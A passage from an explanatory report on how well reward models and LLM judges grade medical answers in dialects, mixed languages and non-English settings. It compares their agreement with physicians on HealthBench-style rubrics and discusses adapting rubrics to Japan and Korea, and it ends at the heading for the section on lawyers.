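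| Do both and send disagreements to a professional | Many translation errors show up as a difference between the two grades | Roughly twice the grading cost, plus the professional's time; errors common to both grades stay hidden |

For medical and legal answers, grading the original text seems the better default where a strong judge is available in that language, with a grade of the English translation as a second check. In both false passes above, a competent grader in the original language would have failed the answer that the English grader passed, and the answer would have gone to a pharmacist or a lawyer because the grades disagreed.

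## What happens when the question or the answer is in a dialect?

Reward models rank answers less accurately in African American Language than in standard English, by 4 percentage points on average in the main test. A computer program produced the dialect text for that test, and the same models did not consistently give lower scores to dialect written by people. Researchers have tested a few LLM judges on dialects of other languages, but hardly ever on medical or legal answers.

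A patient from Busan may write to a hospital in Seoul in the Gyeongsang dialect and get an answer in standard Korean, so the grader has to understand the dialect but not grade it. A clinic in Cairo may want its chatbot to answer in Egyptian Arabic instead of Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety that Arab countries share even though their everyday words differ. Its grader then has to judge dialect text. A clinic in Lisbon may have a grader that learned mostly from Brazilian Portuguese, but European and Brazilian Portuguese are national standards rather than dialects in the usual sense. Spanish and German also have several national standards.

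### Seventeen reward models on African American Language

The two most detailed experiments on reward models are in English, so translation between languages can't explain their results. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The test used 1,843 pairs of answers from RewardBench, excluding programming questions. A program rewrote each question and both answers using ten grammar rules and ten rules that change spelling to match pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

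All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten pairs, by 1 to 7 points, and the loss was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average loss was 4 points, or about 74 pairs, which is roughly half the loss Gureja and colleagues measured when they moved reward models from English to other languages.

One pair is close to the hospital's own use. The question, "Can you help me interpret my blood test results?", was the same in both versions. In standard English, the reward model InternLM2-20B gave the higher score to an answer that warned of its limits and recommended a health professional. After the answers were rewritten in dialect, it gave the higher score to one that offered to review the results and asked the patient to "uploat" them. That spelling looks more like a typing error than dialect, so it is hard to know how the model would score a dialect answer written by a person.

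### Rule-generated and human-written dialect

Mire and colleagues also checked whether the models score a dialect text lower than the same text in standard English. They report an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = average of (r_standard − r_dialect) / standard deviation

A positive d means standard English scored higher. The researchers calculated d for the rule-generated answers and for 2,365 human-written texts, mostly tweets, that people had paired with standard English versions.

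| | Rule-generated dialect | Human-written dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Range of d across the 17 models | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average d (calculated) | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Models that scored standard English significantly higher | 17 | 6 |
| Models that scored dialect significantly higher | 0 | 9 |

SOLAR 10.7B went from 0.47 against the dialect to 0.65 in its favour. But the two sets differ in more than who wrote the dialect. The tweets had no questions, so the team gave the reward models an empty prompt, and tweets are rare in reward models' training data.

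The two sets also differ in which text came first. In the rule-generated set, the dialect version is an altered copy of a standard English answer, while in the human-written set, the standard English is usually someone's rewriting of a dialect text. A reward model that gave lower scores to any altered text would produce both results without preferring either variety.

So a synthetic test can show that a grader reacts to changed grammar and spelling, but it's a poor guide to the penalty real speakers would face. African American Language speakers who checked the spelling rules rated them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The 4-point accuracy loss was also measured only on rule-generated text, because the human-written texts don't come as ranked pairs of answers. That figure may therefore be too high, but it may also be too low, since the rules don't add the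 vocabulary and idioms that people use.

### When only the question is in dialect

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, kept the answer fixed and changed only the question. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems in standard English and in African American Vernacular English, another name for the same variety. Ten reward models scored each correct answer after both versions of its question. With x_s for the standard question, x_d for the dialect question and y for the answer, the gap is

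Δr = r(x_s, y) − r(x_d, y)

| Task | Average gap | Version with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Standard English |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | No significant difference |
| Logic | −0.08 | Dialect |
| Planning | −0.14 | Dialect |

The direction of the effect changed with the task, and the average effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations. These averages pool raw scores from models with different scales, so the models with the widest scales count most. Single models could show larger effects: the published statistics for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model imply an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations in favour of standard English. Two reward models that the Allen Institute for AI built on versions of the same Llama model had effects in opposite directions, +0.41 and −0.19.

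Elle calls these gaps preferences, but they affect the level of the score, not the ranking, so they matter for a pass mark but not for best-of-N. With a pass mark, the same correct answer could reach a patient who asked in the standard language but be withheld from one who asked in dialect.

In another experiment, Elle had the reward models score single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher on average than words found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". Since "Calculate" is a strange answer, we probably can't use the result to predict how a model will score a whole answer.

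An LLM judge that misreads a question is also unlikely to grade the answer well. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of Elle's problems in standard English and 88.0% in dialect, though this tested its ability to answer questions rather than grade answers.

One remedy is to give the judge the question in both the dialect and the standard language. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, 2026) did this for nine Bengali dialects. Native speakers corrected the dialect questions, and 19 chatbots answered in standard Bengali. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received both versions of each question with the chatbot's answer to each. Answers to questions in the Chittagong dialect averaged 5.44 out of 10, compared with 7.68 for Tangail. These scores measure the chatbots' performance, not the judge's. A hospital that copied the method would need someone to write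 a correct standard version of each question.

The judge also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. When human annotators checked a sample, they disagreed with some of the judgments rated 3 or lower, so the team had people re-examine all judgments in that range.

Sami and colleagues compared judges with Lin's concordance correlation, which suits anyone who needs a pass mark because it takes account of both ranking and level:

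ρ_c = 2ρσ_1σ_2 / [σ_1² + σ_2² + (μ_1 − μ_2)²]

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, and the σ's and μ's are the two judges' standard deviations and averages. Suppose both judges' scores have a standard deviation of 1, but one judge always scores a point higher. Their ordinary correlation is 1, while ρ_c is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.67. The team reports 0.861, but this measures agreement between judges, and judges who agree can still misunderstand the dialect in the same way.

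### When the answer is in dialect

Arabic has the most evidence here. *Palm* (2025), a dataset of Arabic questions and answers, compares an LLM judge with people and reports a correlation of 0.76 between their scores for correctness. The comparison used 92 samples in Modern Standard Arabic and 20 each in the dialects of Egypt, Morocco, Syria and Yemen. Because more than half the samples were in the standard variety, the pooled correlation could hide weaker agreement on the dialects.

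In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a judge's scores for translations into Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic were mostly within one point of the human scores on average. The gap was larger for Qwen3-8B, which wrote the worst translations, and this is a concern if the scores are used to filter out bad translations.

A single score for a dialect answer is also ambiguous. Human raters in *AL-QASIDA* (2024) found that chatbots usually did what an Arabic speaker asked but struggled to do it in the right dialect. For this reason, *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) scores accuracy separately from dialect. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) had both a judge and human annotators separately score dialect authenticity, coherence, fluency and formality.

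Even people can find dialect hard to judge in written text. *Dallah* (2024), which describes an Arabic chatbot, notes that raters may take a written answer for Modern Standard Arabic even though it would sound dialectal if read aloud.

A grader that works in the Cairo dialect may not work in the rest of Egypt. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared Cairene with Sa'idi, a less prestigious variety, in 134 sets of matched sentences. Four of five language models assigned the highest probability to the Cairene version about 80% of the time, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did so about half the time. This is a good reason to test graders on the two varieties separately, though it doesn't show that a reward model would score Sa'idi lower. An implicit reward model, for example, scores an answer by how much tuning changed its probability, so a dialect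 that was equally improbable before and after tuning would not lower the score.

For Bengali, the evidence comes mostly from translation and image captions. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), three native speakers of Sylheti and a GPT-5 judge rated the same 200 samples. Both favoured the same prompting method, though they could still have disagreed about many individual translations. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) compared two judges' scores for captions and found correlations of about 0.60 to 0.87 in most varieties, including five regional dialects. In standard Bengali, the judges' average scores were almost identical (0.504 and 0.505), but the correlation was only 0.37, so they still disagreed about which captions were good.

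### Is a consistent judge a good one?

The widest test, in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024), covered 60 varieties in ten groups of languages. It compared three small models' ratings of how toxic a statement was with human ratings. It measured consistency across dialects as 1 minus the average difference in accuracy between the standard variety and its dialects.

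The three judges averaged 96% for consistency but agreed with people only 49% of the time. A judge can score high on consistency by being equally inaccurate everywhere, as the table of accuracy on a three-level scale shows.

| Standard variety and dialect | Mistral-NeMo 8B | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| English, African American | 63.5% → 59.4% | 61.2% → 57.1% |
| Arabic, Moroccan | 57.8% → 51.4% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
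| Bengali, Dhaka | 60.9% → 54.5% | 46.3% → 45.5% |
| Finnish, Ingrian | 53.7% → 36.9% | 45.6% → 44.7% |
| Latvian, East Latvian | 53.0% → 39.0% | 47.6% → 45.9% |

Aya is the more consistent judge in Finnish, but mainly because it also does poorly in the standard language. The measure also compares accuracies rather than individual verdicts, so it misses changes in verdicts that cancel each other out.

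Translation systems or conversion rules produced nearly all the dialect text. The exception is Dhaka Bengali, for which one speaker rephrased the sentences aloud and software transcribed the recordings. Mistral-NeMo's Bengali figures are less reliable than the others because it often failed to give its rating in the required format. These three models are also old and small, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a judge that a hospital would use now.

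### European and Brazilian Portuguese

Suppose a patient in Lisbon asks a chatbot what to take for *constipação*. In Portugal the word normally means a cold, but in Brazil it often means constipation. A chatbot that interprets the word in the Brazilian sense could recommend a laxative, and a grader that makes the same mistake would pass the answer.

This is a realistic risk, because most chatbots lean towards Brazilian Portuguese. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (*P3B3*, 2026) wrote 74 conversations on everyday topics that gave no hint of the user's country, and scored the replies from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). With no instruction about which variety to use, Llama 3.3 70B scored 15.3 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.7. When told to write European Portuguese, they scored 67.8 and 99.8. Models that followed the instruction weakly at first tended to drift back towards Brazilian in later replies,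 so a clinic should also grade answers from late in a conversation.

The judge was good at telling the two varieties apart. On 200 replies, its scores agreed with those of two linguists at a weighted kappa of 0.81, while the linguists agreed with each other at 0.69. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Ferreira and colleagues tested only whether the judge could recognise the variety, and their conversations included no specialised topics. A clinic could use such a judge to flag Brazilian wording, but would still need evidence that the judge can tell whether the medical content is right.

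### Patients who mix languages

Code-switching, or mixing languages within a message, is common in many clinics. *HEALTH-PARIKSHA* (2024) used real questions from Indian patients, some of which mixed languages or contained misspelled English words. An LLM judge compared chatbots' answers with reference answers and agreed with human raters more than 70% of the time on average. That figure covers all the questions, so it doesn't show how well the judge graded answers to the mixed-language ones.

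The chatbots handled mixed languages and Indian English better than misspellings such as "sarjere", presumably for "surgery". They still had trouble with less common terms mixed with English. A test set without misspellings could therefore miss the harder problem.

Human raters don't fully agree about mixed text either. *CHAI for LLMs* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.43 among expert raters judging translations into mixed Hindi and English. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), which covers four Indian languages mixed with English, reports an average of 0.615 on whether the mixing sounded natural, and agreement generally fell as the mixing increased. These raters were judging style and fluency as well as meaning. Physicians might agree more about whether a mixed answer gives the right dose, and that would be more useful to measure.

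Separate pass marks for each language don't work on text that mixes languages, so the hospital could have the chatbot always answer in one language and set the pass mark for that language. The patient's question can still shift the score, as it did in Elle's experiment, so the test answers should be replies to real questions that mix languages.

### Which dialects have no evidence?

| Variety | What researchers have tested | What is missing |
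|---|---|---|
| African American Language | Ranking and score levels of reward models | Pairs of answers written by speakers |
| Arabic dialects | LLM judges on general answers, translations and toxicity | Reward models; medical and legal answers |
| Bengali dialects | LLM judges on general answers, translations, captions and toxicity | Reward models; tests with physicians or lawyers |
| European and Brazilian Portuguese | Whether a judge recognises the variety | Whether it grades content equally well in both |
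| Swiss German and other German dialects | What language models associate with dialect speakers | Any test of grading |
| Regional Spanish and Korean dialects | Nothing in the studies above | Any test of grading |

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) looked at which adjectives models associate with dialect speakers. A model that associates dialect with a lack of education might also grade dialect answers unfairly, but nobody seems to have checked, so the hospital in Seoul has no published result to rely on for its patient from Busan.

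### What should a fair grader reward?

Elle's test assumes that a grader should give two texts with the same meaning the same score, whatever their dialect. This makes sense for correctness, since a dose is right or wrong in any dialect. But a grader that ignores dialect would also give full marks to a correct answer in a dialect the patient can hardly read.

Mire and colleagues are more concerned that reward models push users towards standard English. When the question was in African American Language, all 17 models scored the standard English answer higher than the dialect one, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. When the question was in standard English, the range was 0.39 to 0.96, so the dialect of the question made little difference. These figures also come from rule-generated text and probably overstate the preference. In *Dallah*, by contrast, the judge is told to lower the score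 for words from Modern Standard Arabic.

But users don't always want a chatbot to match their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used their dialect than when it used standard English. Eida and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 exaggerated features of users' dialects, and speakers perceived this as mockery.

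A hospital or law firm may instead require the professional standard. This is easiest to defend for a discharge letter or a contract, which other professionals have to read. Another reason to require it is that many dialects have no fixed spelling. Sami and colleagues had to tell their translation judge to accept several spellings of the same Bengali word, and such variation in a drug's name could be dangerous. However, the requirement disadvantages patients who understand the standard language poorly. In law, the choice of standard also depends on which country's law applies.

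Much of this dispute comes from using one score for both correctness and dialect. It seems better to grade correctness without regard to dialect, and to grade the dialect separately against what the patient or the profession needs. An LLM judge can do this with two criteria in its rubric, while an ordinary reward model would need a second check. The two scores also lead to different actions. A hospital should block an answer that gives the wrong dose, but if the dose is right and the patient can't follow the wording, someone should rewrite it.

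## How well do automated graders agree with physicians outside English?

In Chinese and Japanese, the best LLM judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Several of them are also stricter than physicians, so a pass mark based on physicians' grades may be too high when an LLM does the grading. Both results come from rubrics suited to the country's own health system. A judge using a rubric that was translated but not adapted can mark good local advice as wrong.

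LLM judges are already common in this field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping analysis, covers 134 studies that use them.

### How HealthBench grades an answer

Much of this work starts from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that 262 physicians took part. Each conversation ends with a user message, which a chatbot then answers. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion points, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for an error or a risk.

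The grader, normally GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns a yes or no with a short explanation. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them. But if the criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", the answer doesn't have to mention every example. For a negative criterion, a yes means the answer contains the error the criterion describes.

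The score for one answer is then

score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a patient in Seoul reports chest pain, and the rubric has five criteria (an invented example).

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call 119, the emergency number | +9 | Yes |
| Advises against driving to the hospital | +5 | Yes |
| Asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw | +4 | No |
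| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes |
| Suggests waiting until morning | −8 | No |

The answer gets 16 of 20 possible points, or 0.80. A chatbot's overall score is its average across conversations, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

### Macro-F1

OpenAI checked the grader on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would have fairly high raw agreement with them.

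OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. For either verdict, let a be the number of cases in which both raters gave it, and b and c the numbers in which only one of them did. Then

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 values. In the first section's example of 200 Korean answers, the physician and the grader both passed 140, both failed 20, and disagreed on 40, split evenly. F1 is 280/320 = 0.875 for passes and 40/80 = 0.5 for failures, so macro-F1 is 0.69. A grader that passed all 200 would get an F1 of 0 for failures and a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

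OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 combinations and got 0.707. No grader could agree with every physician, because the physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most about whether an answer should have asked for more information (30.0%).

The 0.709 covers the whole validation set, so it can't show how well the grader works in Korean. For example, if 95% of the answers were in English and 5% in Korean, a grader that agreed with physicians on 80% of the English answers and only 50% of the Korean ones would still have an overall agreement of 78.5%. Outside medicine, the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* lists a study in which a judge had very low agreement with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

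HealthBench includes conversations in Italian, Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, among other languages, but all its rubrics are in English. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports exploratory checks in Spanish. English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers, and translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' average score. The checks didn't measure agreement with physicians, so they don't show which version of the rubric was fairer.

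Clinicians do not always speak the language of the conversations they rate. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental health subset, English-speaking reviewers rated 123 non-English conversations using machine translations.

### Chinese

The largest comparison outside English is in Chinese. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians in China wrote 2,500 new cases from their own practice, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. Zheng and colleagues then collected answers to 250 of the cases from 11 chatbots and had two separate groups of physicians judge the answers. One group had 90 members, mostly residents, and the other had 45, mostly attending physicians. Each group gave 82,500 verdicts on the 2,750 answers.

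| Grader | Macro-F1 with group 1 | With group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

The two groups of physicians agreed with each other at 0.772 on average, so GPT-5.1 and the untrained Qwen model did about as well as another physician would. Qwen3-8B is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

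The test on which the trained judge looks better than a physician was easier than it seems. The judge learned from verdicts on 12 other chatbots' answers, apparently to the same 250 cases, since the physicians graded 23 chatbots on 250 cases in all. The result shows that the judge can grade a new chatbot's answers, but not that it can grade answers to a new medical question, which a hospital would also need.

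GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the two groups of physicians. It judged 36.9% of criteria met, while they judged 51.0% and 54.3% met, a difference of four or five criteria per answer.

GPT-5.1's strictness affects the benchmark's pass mark. The team set the mark by asking physicians to answer 285 of the cases and having other physicians grade those answers, which met an average of 10.19 out of 30 criteria. An answer therefore earns credit in the main metric only if it meets at least 10. But GPT-5.1 grades the chatbots, and it would credit an answer with about 10 criteria where a physician would credit it with 14, so the chatbots face a stricter standard than the physicians did. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the strictness and chose GPT-5.1 partly because of it. Rankings changed less than scores did, and GPT-5.1 and the trained judge shared four of their top five chatbots.

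### Japanese

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan. Two physicians from a group of eight judged one chatbot answer per consultation, and the research team, led by its physician members, settled their disagreements. This produced 997 settled verdicts on 77 answers. The table compares four of the nine grader set-ups with those verdicts. The last two columns concern the score of a whole answer, which has a maximum of 1.

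| Grader | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Average error in score | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.851 | 0.70 | 0.144 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.70 | 0.187 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | 0.69 | 0.184 | −0.141 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.59 | 0.261 | −0.219 |

On 911 verdicts, the two physicians agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of only 0.756 and a kappa of 0.51. Hisada and colleagues point out that all nine graders did better than this.

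Even so, the best graders are probably only about as reliable as one physician. Suppose two physicians are each right on 86% of verdicts and make their mistakes independently. They would agree with each other only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. A grader that is also right 86% of the time would seem to beat them by 10 points, although it is no better than either. The appendix gives a closer comparison, in which the individual physicians matched the settled verdicts at 0.858 and 0.898, slightly above the best grader. This comparison favours the physicians, because the team built the settled verdicts from their judgements.

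A check in English supports the same conclusion. On 52 of the consultations, English-language graders agreed with individual, unsettled physician verdicts at 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians agreed with each other at 0.728.

All nine graders gave lower scores than the settled verdicts would have produced. The bias was largest for GPT-6.1-Sol, although GPT-6.1 was the most consistent judge across languages in the multiple-choice test described earlier. Consistency on questions with one right answer seems a poor guide to how a judge will apply a medical rubric.

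Even the best grader was off by an average of 0.144 per answer. With a pass mark of 0.70, the filter that the hospital in Seoul is considering could easily let an answer that deserved 0.60 reach a patient.

### Indian languages, French, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba

*HEALTH-PARIKSHA*, the study of Indian patients' questions about cataract surgery, provides limited evidence about agreement with physicians. Doctors approved the reference answers, but native speakers who worked for a data company graded how closely five chatbots' answers to 183 questions matched those references, on a scale from 0 to 2. Only one person graded each answer, so GPT-4o's agreement with the graders can't be compared with the graders' agreement with each other. GPT-4o's average agreement of more than 70% includes 100 English questions, and the other languages had between 14 questions (Telugu) and 27 (Tamil).

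GPT-4o ranked the five chatbots in the same order as people did in every language except Telugu. It also scored the best chatbot's Telugu answers lower than people did, giving them an average of 0.77 compared with 1.31. In Kannada, both averages were 0.96. The Telugu gap may not be typical, because there were so few questions.

The doctors on the project said that factual correctness mattered most, but the human raters assessed only similarity to the reference. The study therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4o recognised factual errors.

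In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two chatbots answered 30 HealthBench questions in six languages. Two medical experts per language graded the answers in French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba without knowing which chatbot had written them, while GPT-5.5 graded the English answers. Both chatbots got their lowest scores in English, at 0.44 and 0.51, compared with 0.52 to 0.72 in the other languages. The paper attributes the variation to the chatbots, but the grader also changed. LLM judges were stricter than physicians in Chinese and Japanese, so the low English scores may be due to a stricter grader rather than worse answers. The study would have shown which explanation was right if GPT-5.5 had also graded the answers in the other five languages.

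| Language | Answers graded by people | Who graded them | LLM judge | Judge's agreement with people | People's agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2,750 | 135 physicians in two groups | GPT-5.1 | Macro-F1 0.759 | Macro-F1 0.772 |
| Japanese | 77 | 8 physicians, two per answer | Qwen3.8-27B | Macro-F1 0.851, kappa 0.70 | Macro-F1 0.756, kappa 0.51 |
| English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil, Telugu | 915 | Native speakers, one per answer | GPT-4o | Above 70% on average | Not measured |
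| French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Yoruba | 300 | Two medical experts per language | None; GPT-5.5 graded only English | Not comparable | No figure given here |

The first two rows can't be compared directly, because the Japanese judge was tested against settled verdicts and the Chinese one against individual physicians' verdicts. Neither result shows how well either judge would do in Arabic or German.

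### A correct translation can still be the wrong rubric

Even a correctly translated criterion can be accurate in one country and wrong in another. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, looked for such cases in HealthBench. They translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese, then had GPT-4.1 answer them and grade its own Japanese answers against the English rubrics. The average score was 0.446, compared with 0.479 in English. No clinicians took part, so the study doesn't show how often the grades were right.

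Gemini 2.5 Flash also classified the material by whether it would suit Japan. It labeled 82% of the conversations usable as they were, but only 39% of what the paper calls criteria. The counts for criteria add up to exactly 5,000, so Gemini probably gave one label to each conversation's whole rubric. If so, a single foreign telephone number could put a rubric of a dozen criteria in the group that needs changes. In the later study, which involved physicians, at least 335 of 1,022 criteria (33%) needed adapting to Japan, though the sample was not random.

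In one example from the 2025 paper, GPT-4.1 recommended fish, tofu and natto for a patient with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. The grader failed the answer on a criterion whose examples of protein included cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Hisada and colleagues see this as a clash between Japanese food and a Western rubric. But the grader's instructions say that an answer needn't mention every example, so the grader is partly at fault. The verdict may still have been right, because the answer didn't recommend eating more protein to feel full, which the criterion required.

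A more serious example is a criterion about short-term, unsupervised use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid, on the scalp. Gemini flagged this use as inappropriate in Japan, where the drug requires a prescription. A chatbot could therefore earn points for advice that a Japanese pharmacist couldn't act on.

The *JHealthBench-L* study gives more cases.

| Subject | In the translated rubric | In the version for Japan |
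|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | Brazilian numbers, including 192 | 119 |
| Blood pressure | Stages from the American Heart Association | Stages from the Japanese Society of Hypertension |
| Blood thinner | Enoxaparin, a low-molecular-weight heparin | Unfractionated heparin |
| Health checks | Providers in the insurer's network | Municipal, employer or health insurance providers |

Replacing a product's name in a rubric isn't always enough. In a case about cough syrup, the original rubric penalised a statement about a product's ingredients. That statement is true of the Japanese product, which has different ingredients, so the physicians had to rewrite the criterion's logic.

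### How much does adaptation change the grades?

Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with the translated criteria and with the adapted ones, using 44 consultations whose text was identical in both versions. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording had changed, and on 25.5% of those that the team had adapted to Japan. The grader also changed 7.3% of its verdicts on criteria that were the same in both versions, so some change would have occurred anyway.

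In one consultation, about acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, not to drive, and to use #7119, a Japanese telephone advice line. This answer scored 0.51 with the translated rubric, because it didn't give the Brazilian emergency numbers or recommend aspirin, and 0.84 with the adapted rubric. Eighteen chatbots each gave three answers to this consultation. None of the 54 answers met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, which was worth 9 points, but 48 met the adapted criterion. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number.

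Most of this doesn't show up in the averages. The average score across the 18 chatbots rose by only 0.027 with the adapted version, and their ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.817). The translated rubric is probably good enough for a developer who only wants to know which chatbot is best in Japanese, but a hospital using it to filter individual answers would have held back the correct advice about chest pain.

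The team's procedure could serve as a model for Korea. GPT-5.5 translated each consultation and drafted adapted criteria with Japanese sources. A specialist then accepted, rewrote or deleted each criterion, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The specialists wrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, and both reviewers approved 93.6%. The team budgeted 80 physician-hours for 80 consultations, and the work cost about 860,000 yen.

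The physicians were still necessary. GPT-5.5 tended to add conditions to criteria, while the physicians removed duplicates and changed the points. Reviewers also found five criteria that looked Japanese but kept a foreign assumption, including one that named a Japanese institution for a service that doesn't exist in Japan. A Korean hospital starting from the Japanese version would face the same problem. Korea also uses 119 for emergencies, but #7119 is a Japanese service.

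Adaptation also exposed errors in HealthBench itself, which even a perfect translation would have preserved. These made up more than a third of the problems corrected during quality control. In one case about sertraline, an antidepressant, an answer could gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice about skipping a dose. Another criterion deducted 8 points for telling the user what to do while waiting for an ambulance, even though this is good advice.

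*HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, had two experts revise each translation, which raised chatbots' scores in some cases and lowered them in others. But revising a question's translation doesn't by itself make an American standard of care valid in Japan.

### Criticism from other countries

*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) applied HealthBench to Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. Some answers lost points for citing Indian law or prices, because the rubric assumed American legal protections or costs in dollars. The paper suggests keeping HealthBench as a base and adding checks for each region, with dates so users know when the checks become outdated.

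In a Kenyan critique summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Mutisya and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion over stronger evidence, neglects tropical diseases and makes Western clinical assumptions. They proposed building criteria from clinical guidelines instead, but didn't test the idea.

*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked physicians' criteria against guidelines, mostly using Gemini 3 Flash. The 1,135 criteria came from HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench based on clinicians' own conversations with chatbots. The paper found that guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. This answers part of the Kenyan objection, but a criterion that fits one country's guideline may still contradict another's.

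### Disagreements about tone and missed dangers

Macro-F1 and kappa count every criterion equally, so they can't distinguish a disagreement about tone from a missed danger. In the chest pain example above, if the grader wrongly decides that the answer doesn't use plain language, it makes one mistake in five verdicts and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the answer suggests waiting until morning and the grader overlooks this, it also makes one mistake in five, but it gives 0.80 to an answer that should score 0.40 and could lead to the patient's death.

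Penalty points help only if the grader notices the error. Even then, an answer's other merits can outweigh a dangerous sentence. An answer that earned all 60 positive points on a rubric and lost 8 for a dangerous error would still score 0.87. It seems safer for a hospital to reject any answer that meets a serious negative criterion, whatever its total score.

*ClinConsensus* doesn't weight its criteria or penalise unsafe advice separately, so its agreement figures can't show how many dangerous errors GPT-5.1 missed. GPT-5.1's strictness doesn't show this either, because a grader that tends not to mark criteria as "met" would fail some good answers on positive criteria but miss errors on negative ones.

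Physicians disagree with each other about more than tone. In HealthBench, they disagreed in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals and in 19.2% about hedging (how an answer expresses uncertainty). Zheng and colleagues found that low agreement often involved plausible answers that left an important point implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. A hospital could reduce these disagreements with more precise criteria, such as one requiring the answer to name the symptoms that mean the patient should call 119.

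High raw agreement on safety can also mislead. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open models judged answers to 270 medical questions on eight aspects of safety. Raw agreement with people ranged from 68% to 99%. If unsafe answers were rare, a judge that rated every answer safe could match these figures, so a hospital needs to know what share of the unsafe answers the judge caught.

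A rubric can also miss an error its authors didn't foresee. If no criterion mentions a drug interaction that the chatbot invented, the grader has nothing to mark as wrong. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests for this by inserting one medical error into an answer and checking whether the score falls, using HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. A Korean hospital could do the same with errors its physicians consider dangerous, such as a tenfold overdose written in Korean. Each altered answer needs only one change, so physicians could prepare many quickly.

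### LLM judges and reward models

All the graders in these comparisons are LLM judges, including the Qwen model that learned from Chinese physicians' verdicts. The results therefore don't show whether a reward model trained on English preferences, like the one the hospital's engineer found in the first section, would agree with Chinese, Japanese or Korean physicians.

The gap matters because the grading here depends heavily on the rubric, and an ordinary reward model doesn't take one as input. To adapt such a model, a hospital would probably need Korean physicians to rank or label answers for further training. It could first test the model directly by having it score answers that those physicians have already graded.

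## How well do automated graders agree with lawyers outside English?

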